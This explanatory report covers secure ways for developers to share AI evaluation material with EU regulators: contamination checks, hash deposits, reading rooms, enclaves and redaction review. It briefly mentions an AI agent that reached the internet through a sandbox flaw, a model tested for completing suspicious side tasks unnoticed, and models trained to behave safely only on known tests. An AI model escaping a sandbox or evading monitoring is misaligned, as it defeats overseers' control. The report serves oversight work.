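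A canary string can still reveal a leak after the fact. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. Failure to complete it doesn't rule out a leak, because the model may have trained on a copy without the string or may not have retained it.

Testers can also hold back some tasks and compare a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new problems in the style of a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little sign of this.

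In the cyber example, the developer could send the AI Office 160 tasks and keep 40 to itself. If a later model did much better on the 160 than on the 40, that would suggest a leak. But with only 40 tasks held back, a gap of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance, even if the model either always solves a given task or never does. The two sets would also have to be equally difficult. And the AI Office couldn't check the 40 tasks for faults.

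Neither method restores a leaked test, so somebody has to create new tasks. Replacing chatbot questions is fairly cheap, but replacing simulated networks that took experts months to build is very expensive.

### Material that could help an attacker

Some test material would be dangerous if it leaked, even if no model ever trained on it. There does not appear to be an agreed scale for grading this danger, but evaluators generally ask how directly an item would help someone carry out an attack.

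Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They could do this because they had removed sensitive information and chosen questions that test knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to solve practical laboratory problems, and its questions are kept off the internet and shared with selected organisations. McCaslin and colleagues' redacted specimen shows how to handle an item that contains a full set of dangerous instructions.

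This practice implies that an evaluation can cover a dangerous subject without being dangerous itself. A multiple-choice question about viruses may reveal no more than a textbook, but a worked protocol for enhancing a virus might save an attacker months. Nobody could recall the protocol once it leaked, or repair the weakness it exploits. The extra harm is hard for outsiders to estimate because it would depend on what the attacker could already learn from published research or downloadable models.

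A leak from an intelligence agency offers a useful precedent for cyber material. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that are widely believed to have come from the US National Security Agency. One exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, criminals or spies used the tool in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals across England.

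A test task is usually less useful to an attacker than a finished weapon, but one that relies on a real flaw could do the same kind of damage, as could a successful trajectory for it. A developer can reduce the danger by reporting the flaw and sending the task only after a repair is available. Judging by WannaCry, waiting a month after the repair is released may not be enough.

If the public can't use the model, a leak of the 300 successful trajectories would also give outsiders some of the model's skill. They could use these records to train a weaker model on the same kind of work. How much it would learn from 300 examples is uncertain, but developers do train models on records of successful attempts.

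No publicly known attack appears to have relied on stolen evaluation material. That is only mildly reassuring, because until recently few evaluations contained anything worth stealing.

### Elicitation, environment and code

Elicitation techniques can be valuable even when they are very short. OpenAI nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. It published them, but a developer that found a similar change for paid programming work might have preferred to keep it secret. A competitor that learned of the change could use it within days, and the developer would struggle to prove where the competitor got the idea.

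A leaked description of how to overcome a model's safeguards could help people misuse the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can usually change the safeguards after a leak, but one that has released the weights publicly can't fix the copies people already have. The same leak is therefore more dangerous for an open model, although determined attackers can also experiment on an open model themselves.

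The computing environment falls somewhere in the middle. The flaw that let OpenAI's agent reach the internet was in an ordinary supporting program, so an outsider with a list of such programs and their versions would know where to start looking for flaws. The developer could update the programs or rearrange the network, which would soon make an old list mostly useless. Passwords and access keys would be much more dangerous, but nobody needs them to check a test result, so the developer should remove them before sharing anything.

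Harness code is often the least sensitive of the technical parts. Britain's AI Security Institute makes its harness, Inspect, freely available, and OpenAI has published the code of its Codex command-line agent. Both evidently think the benefits of publishing outweigh the harm. A proprietary scaffold can be more sensitive. After Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, it asked the hosting site GitHub to remove copies, so it clearly saw some value in keeping the code private. Nobody outside the industry can tell how much competitors learned from it.

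### The parts ranked by harm

The ranking below puts physical danger ahead of commercial loss, and permanent harm ahead of harm the owner can repair. It divides test data by content, because a single rank for all 200 tasks would make little sense if five of them relied on real flaws.

| Rank | Material | Main harm if it leaked | Could the owner repair the damage? | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
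| 1 | Biological or chemical answers with working instructions, and trajectories that contain them | Help with a mass-casualty attack | No | Reasoning; no known case |
| 2 | Cyber tasks and trajectories that exploit real flaws | Attacks on systems still in use | Partly, once users install repairs | Evidence from WannaCry; reasoning for test tasks |
| 3 | Elicitation techniques, including private scaffolds | Misuse of the model; loss of know-how | Safeguards often; know-how no | Evidence that small changes matter; reasoning about misuse |
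| 4 | Other unpublished tasks, answers and trajectories | Unreliable scores for later models | Yes, by writing a new test | Good evidence of contamination from public tests |
| 5 | Computing environment, without passwords or keys | Help with breaking into the developer's systems | Usually | Reasoning, with some support from the July attack |
| 6 | General harness code | Small loss of know-how | Rarely necessary | Evidence that organisations publish such code |
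| 7 | Written method and scoring rules, without answers | Usually very little | Rarely necessary | Reasoning; proposed standards call for publication |

The order of the third and fourth ranks is the most debatable. A non-profit evaluator with one carefully built test and no commercial secrets would have good reason to reverse them. A developer whose model anyone can download might move techniques for defeating safeguards to second, since it could not recall the model after a leak.

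## Ways to share or inspect the material securely

A working attack on hospital software needs far more protection than a list of scoring rules. The AI Office and a developer may therefore want to share different parts of an evaluation package in different ways. For example, the developer could send its less sensitive files and let officials inspect the rest on the developer's computers.

| Arrangement | What it can show | What it hides | Who must trust whom | Has anyone tried it? |
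|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected transfer of encrypted files to named readers | Anything in the files | Only what the developer removes | The developer trusts the readers and the Commission's security | Yes, in other industries |
| Hash deposit, a digital fingerprint sent in advance | Whether the files have changed since | The files themselves | The AI Office trusts the developer to use those files in the test | Common for software, but apparently not for AI evaluations |
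| Reading room on the developer's premises | Anything in the files on display | Whatever the developer doesn't display | The AI Office trusts the developer to show everything | Yes, at OpenAI |
| Supervised rerun on the developer's machines | Whether the score recurs, and how other settings change it | Usually the model's weights | The AI Office trusts that the machines run the right model | Partly: outside evaluators test models remotely, usually with their own tasks |
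| Secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer | Whether agreed code ran on agreed data | Each side's material from the other | Both sides trust the chip maker and the software | Yes, with a lightweight commercial model |
| Zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical check | Whether a particular model produced an answer | The model and, if necessary, the question | Both sides trust the proof software | Only in research |

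### Protected transfer

A protected transfer begins with an inventory, which in the cyber example would cover the 200 tasks, the harness, the written method, the settings, the elicitation techniques and the 2,000 trajectories, with a version number and an owner for each. Officials could then see whether anything was missing, and the developer would notice that it needed the security firm's consent for 50 of the tasks. The developer would then grade each item by the harm a leak would do. If five tasks used real flaws, it could handle those separately and send the other 195 under ordinary protection.

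The developer would also log everything it removed. The European Commission's implementing regulation provides for such descriptions only in formal proceedings, but a log is useful at any stage, because an official who sees only a black box can't tell whether the text underneath is worth asking for. Three entries for the cyber evaluation might look like this:

| Removed | Reason | Description left in its place | Who can see the original |
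|---|---|---|---|
| Part of task 57 | Public security | About 30 commands that exploit an unrepaired flaw in hospital software | Two named officials, on the developer's premises |
| One scaffold prompt | Business secret | About 200 words telling the model how to recover from a failed command | Named officials, in an encrypted file |
| Tasks 101 to 150 | Licence | 50 tasks from a security firm, similar to tasks 1 to 100 | Named officials, once the firm agrees |

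Encryption protects files in transit to the AI Office and in storage, but not after an official opens them, so the developer will also want to limit who can read which files. Charnock and colleagues suggest screening the readers, dividing duties among several people, and recording who opened each file and what they did with it.

The developer can also mark each reader's copy. If five sentences in the written method each have two equally good wordings, there are 2^5 = 32 combinations. The developer can then give 32 readers unique copies and trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. Two readers who compared their copies could find the marks and remove them. Marked copies of the tasks would also be unsuitable for rerunning the evaluation, since even a small change in wording might affect the score.

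Deletion is hard to verify because nobody can prove that no copy survives. One common solution is to store the files only in encrypted form and destroy the key when the work ends, which makes forgotten backups unreadable too. This fails if someone has saved a decrypted copy.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of letting outsiders test a model. Google supported the project, which did not consider access by regulators. But at least three of the risks would apply to an office that holds evaluation packages: accidental exposure, stolen login details and accounts that stay open after the work ends. The paper also assigns responsibility for each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. The AI Office and a developer would need to agree on a similar division, or each might assume that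 the other was closing old accounts.

### How files reach the Commission

Article 14 of the implementing regulation requires companies to send documents and other information digitally, and to sign documents with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats like a handwritten one. A document counts as received on the day the Commission acknowledges it. The Commission may issue technical specifications for these transfers and could use them to require encryption, which the article doesn't mention.

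Files that contain "viruses, malware or other threats" are among those that count as not received. The drafters presumably wanted to keep infected files off the Commission's computers, but the rule, read literally, could also cover cyber test data. A task that includes a working attack arguably contains malware, and so does a trajectory in which the model wrote one. This is only one reading, and no public case appears to have tested it.

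If this reading is right, a developer could send all 200 tasks on time and still miss its deadline. The Commission would have to tell the developer about the problem without undue delay and give it a reasonable time to respond and fix it. But removing the attacks might remove what officials wanted to check. Encrypting the files might get them past a virus scanner without changing what they contain. A reluctant developer could also use the rule as an excuse to send nothing.

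The developer and the Commission could avoid this by agreeing in advance on how officials will access the dangerous tasks. Officials could inspect them on the developer's machines, or the Commission could provide an isolated computer to receive them. The rule on malware covers only digital transmission, so it might not apply to a drive sent by registered mail, but Article 14 allows mail only in exceptional circumstances.

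Under the same article, a document also counts as not received if any part of it is "inoperable or unusable". This may help the AI Office deal with poor submissions, since a developer that sent a harness that would not start has arguably not met its deadline.

### Fixing the record in advance

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a hash that is usually written as 64 characters. If the developer changes one comma in the file, the hash will be completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to make another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore deposit a hash with the AI Office without revealing the package, and officials can later check whether the files they receive are the original ones.

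For the cyber evaluation, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Before the test, the developer adds a random string rᵢ to each task and computes the task's hash: hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ taskᵢ). H is the hash method, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.
2. The developer joins the 200 hashes in order and hashes the resulting list: R = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₂₀₀). It sends R to the AI Office, which records the date.
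3. As soon as the test ends, the developer does the same for the 2,000 trajectories and the settings.
4. Months later, the AI Office asks for task 57. The developer sends the task, its random string and the list of 200 hashes. Officials hash the task, compare the result with the 57th entry, and check that the list still produces R.

The officials then know that task 57 hasn't changed, but they learn nothing about the contents of the other 199 tasks. The random string matters when a file is very short. Without it, anyone could find the answer to a multiple-choice question by hashing A, B, C and D and seeing which hash matched.

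This would settle some doubts about a developer's records. If the developer had started with 250 tasks and dropped 50 awkward ones after seeing the results, the list would still have 250 entries. If officials picked trajectories by number after the deposit, the developer could not keep redrawing the sample, and any edit to an embarrassing record would show.

A developer could still cheat by running 2,500 attempts and depositing only the 2,000 it liked, or by depositing several packages and later pointing to the most convenient one. The AI Office could make this harder by asking for the planned number of tasks and attempts along with the first hash, and by counting the deposits.

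The hash also doesn't prove that the developer used the deposited tasks. Officials could check this from the trajectories, which record the instructions the model received. The hash doesn't reveal mistakes in the tasks either. If 20 tasks are impossible as written, a matching hash shows only that they were already impossible when they were deposited.

The developer must also keep the files, because a hash is useless without them. The Code's ten-year file contains only descriptions, so the AI Office would need a separate commitment from the developer to preserve the package itself. Apart from storing the files, a deposit would take few resources, as the hashes of all 2,000 trajectories would take up about 64 kilobytes. It is therefore a little surprising that no developer appears to have made such a deposit with a regulator for a dangerous-capability test.

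### Reading rooms and supervised reruns

In a reading room, officials read the developer's files on its premises and take away only their notes. The developer can keep the officials' devices off its wireless network, escort them and record which files they open. Officials can see whatever the developer chooses to show them, so their main difficulty is knowing whether it has left anything out.

METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had this difficulty when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, Reuters reports. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit. Both organisations praised the access they eventually got, but inspectors who knew less about such records might not have noticed the gaps. A hash deposit would help because officials could count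 the entries and ask for any missing records.

Reading rooms also suit short documents better than trajectories, because nobody can read 2,000 trajectories in a week. Officials would need search tools and probably an AI model to read the records. Unless the developer allowed this software into the room, officials would have to rely on the developer's own model to find evidence against the developer.

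In a supervised rerun, officials choose the tasks and settings, the developer's machines run the test, and the officials read the new trajectories. Article 2 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission set minimum requirements for speed and capacity when it demands access to a model. Without such requirements, a developer could comply by providing a connection so slow that a test of 2,000 attempts took months.

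Officials also need to know which version of the model is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants at the May workshop thought current methods could prove this. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would tie a model's outputs to a particular set of weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that already lets customers check which versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions are approved.

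Officials could also check some answers by giving the same inputs to a trusted copy of the model. But even identical copies may give slightly different answers, partly because chips can get a different result when they add the same numbers in a different order. At the workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that deals with this problem.

These methods don't help if the developer can refuse to take part. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before but had no power to require testing. The Commission has that power over models on the EU market.

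### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of all the software it is running. Before sending any data, users can compare this hash with the one they expect.

Two organisations that distrust each other can run a test together in an enclave. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and each approves the code that will handle them. Once both have checked the signed hash, they send their material encrypted. The enclave runs the approved code, sends the result to the agreed recipient and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory. The party that starts the enclave can turn it off early but has no other advantage.

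A developer may want to hide its code as well as its model. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer redact the secret parts of the code. A program would then check that the redacted code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried a simpler version in 2024 with Anthropic and what is now Britain's AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners replaced their confidential material with GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of test data from a biology dataset. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing and approving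 the computation.

The 2026 pilot with Google used OpenMined's software to test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without either side seeing the other's material. The two evaluators were AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects that included weapons and cyberattacks, and its staff decrypted and judged the answers to them. The Singapore institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, consider this secrecy particularly important for highly sensitive evaluations, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies.

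OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the 2026 tests as the first in which both sides protected real confidential material. Trask and colleagues admit several gaps in that protection. Google could not rewrite the model's software using only open components, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild one layer of the software to confirm its hash. Google also ran the service that signed and verified the report on what was inside the enclave.

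An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against its users. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company, the verifier and the owner of the model under test, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, with checks by Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA. The AI Office could likewise insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result.

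Model size is a more serious obstacle. The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes. Two terabytes of weights alone would fill 25 such chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for running such models at scale and weak against skilled attackers with access to the hardware. Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from earlier enclaves, for example by causing faults in the chip.

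Enclaves would add little to the computing cost if they could handle the larger models. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of under 5%, which would add less than $1,000 to the $20,000 that 2,000 cyber attempts might cost. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

The cyber evaluation would also need its target machines inside the enclave, or in a second, securely connected enclave. Otherwise the model's commands would leave the enclave, and whoever ran the target machines could read them. The 2026 pilots did not face this problem because they used written prompts.

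An enclave's usefulness depends partly on what it releases. If officials received only a score of 15%, they would know that the approved code had produced it, but not that a harness fault had caused 400 of the failures. To find the fault, they would also need the trajectories, perhaps with the dangerous commands blacked out. An enclave is therefore most useful for protecting an evaluator's questions from the developer, and less useful to a regulator that wants to find mistakes in the developer's own test.

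EleutherAI, a research group, applied the idea to a language model's private training data, letting outsiders run tests on the data without seeing its sensitive contents. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's and the data owner's material, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special hardware that could also prove a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training.

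### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. For example, a developer could deposit a hash of its model's weights and later prove that the model with that hash had produced a certain answer. Officials would check the proof on their own computer without seeing the weights or having to trust the developer's machines or a chip maker.

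Proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer to compute than the answers. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the run it covers, a two-hour attempt would need 83 days of computing, and the cyber evaluation has 2,000 attempts. Researchers have narrowed the gap over the past two years, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Until then, a developer might prove a few short answers that officials pick at random.

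A proof would also cover only the computation it describes. It could show that the deposited model wrote a certain command, but not that the target machine responded as recorded in the trajectory, unless the proof covered that machine too. And it couldn't show whether the developer sells the model it tested.

### Checking a developer's redactions

An outsider who has read the full version of a report can tell the public whether the redactions are fair. METR has done this for two of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions and asked it to comment publicly. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests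 fairly against the public's, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. They covered details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations. Only the comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with an earlier model and with Opus 4.1 mattered to METR's assessment. METR agreed that these should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The final public report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, along with some details on Opus 4.1.

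METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and five redactions. METR again accepted the redactions, with some reservations. One passage that Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had withheld another for public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention the company's own security. METR also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

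A redaction check covers only what the developer wrote down and then removed. Anthropic also told METR things that never appeared in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them. For example, Anthropic said privately that an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR published this in its review.

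METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of a later review of Anthropic's work on automated research, with an appendix on the differences between them. Regulators could ask developers to do the same with their own reports.

In the EU, these checks mainly benefit the public, because signatories must send the AI Office the unredacted Model Report. They would be more useful to officials in California, who have no routine right to see the unredacted text.

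### What outside evaluators may report

An evaluator's report usually reaches the AI Office through the developer, if their contract allows it. Developers and evaluators could agree in advance that the evaluator may send its full report directly to the AI Office, which already has to keep it confidential.

Whether evaluators may publish their findings is more contentious. Embedded evaluators come from outside a company but work inside it, and they see much more than an ordinary tester. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

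Reuters then reported, citing unnamed people, that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict control over publications, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it already knew could choose their methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

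OpenAI's approach seems workable if someone independent has read the original and can judge the redactions. A developer's right to approve the whole report is more worrying, because the public might never learn that a report was blocked. A contract that Reuters saw lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information. Readers may need the information a developer considers confidential to judge the risk.

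These terms have some precedent. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of models from 2025 shows that OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about models already on the market, but reviewed anything based on pre-release tests. Sato, who works at METR, listed what one public METR report left out after such a review, including some longer extracts from a model's reasoning. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

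Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood stood by their report on the Hugging Face attack and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that they had drafted and redacted it with care not to discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings and be protected from retaliation.

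### Experts who work for the Commission

An expert the Commission appoints to evaluate a model doesn't depend on the developer for access. Under Article 3 of the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's previous appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the past 12 months.

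An embedded evaluator at Anthropic would have such a contract. The regulation requires the Commission to consider contracts but does not automatically disqualify people who have them. The choice is awkward because the people who best understand developers' evaluations have often worked with developers recently.

Experts must keep sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission, so they can't privately agree with a developer to hide a finding from it. They must also maintain proper security throughout the appointment and have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials. Article 3 sets no waiting period before an expert takes a job with a developer. It relies on the duty of secrecy to stop the expert from using what they learned.

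### Keeping tests secret from the developer

Regulators and evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to behave safely only on those questions. The Code bans developers from storing evaluators' test runs without permission, and some developers have made similar promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Google said that they did not retain this material, and OpenAI offered the same on request if it was technically feasible. Evaluators have few ways to confirm such promises, which is one reason to use an enclave.

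Under Article 2(3), the Commission may have a provider disable logging only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Splitting the log in two could answer most of the objections that trade associations and actuaries raised to this power. The provider would record who connected, when, and how much computing they used. The prompts and answers would go into a separate file that only the Commission could decrypt, and the provider would receive a hash of that file at the end of each day. If the Commission later relied on the results, it could open the file, and the provider could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. Article 2(3) seems to allow this, since it doesn't require the Commission to have all logging disabled.

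The developer would still learn something from its half of the log. If officials ran 2,000 long attempts in which the model kept sending commands to outside machines, the developer could probably guess, without seeing any prompts, that they were testing the model's cyber abilities.
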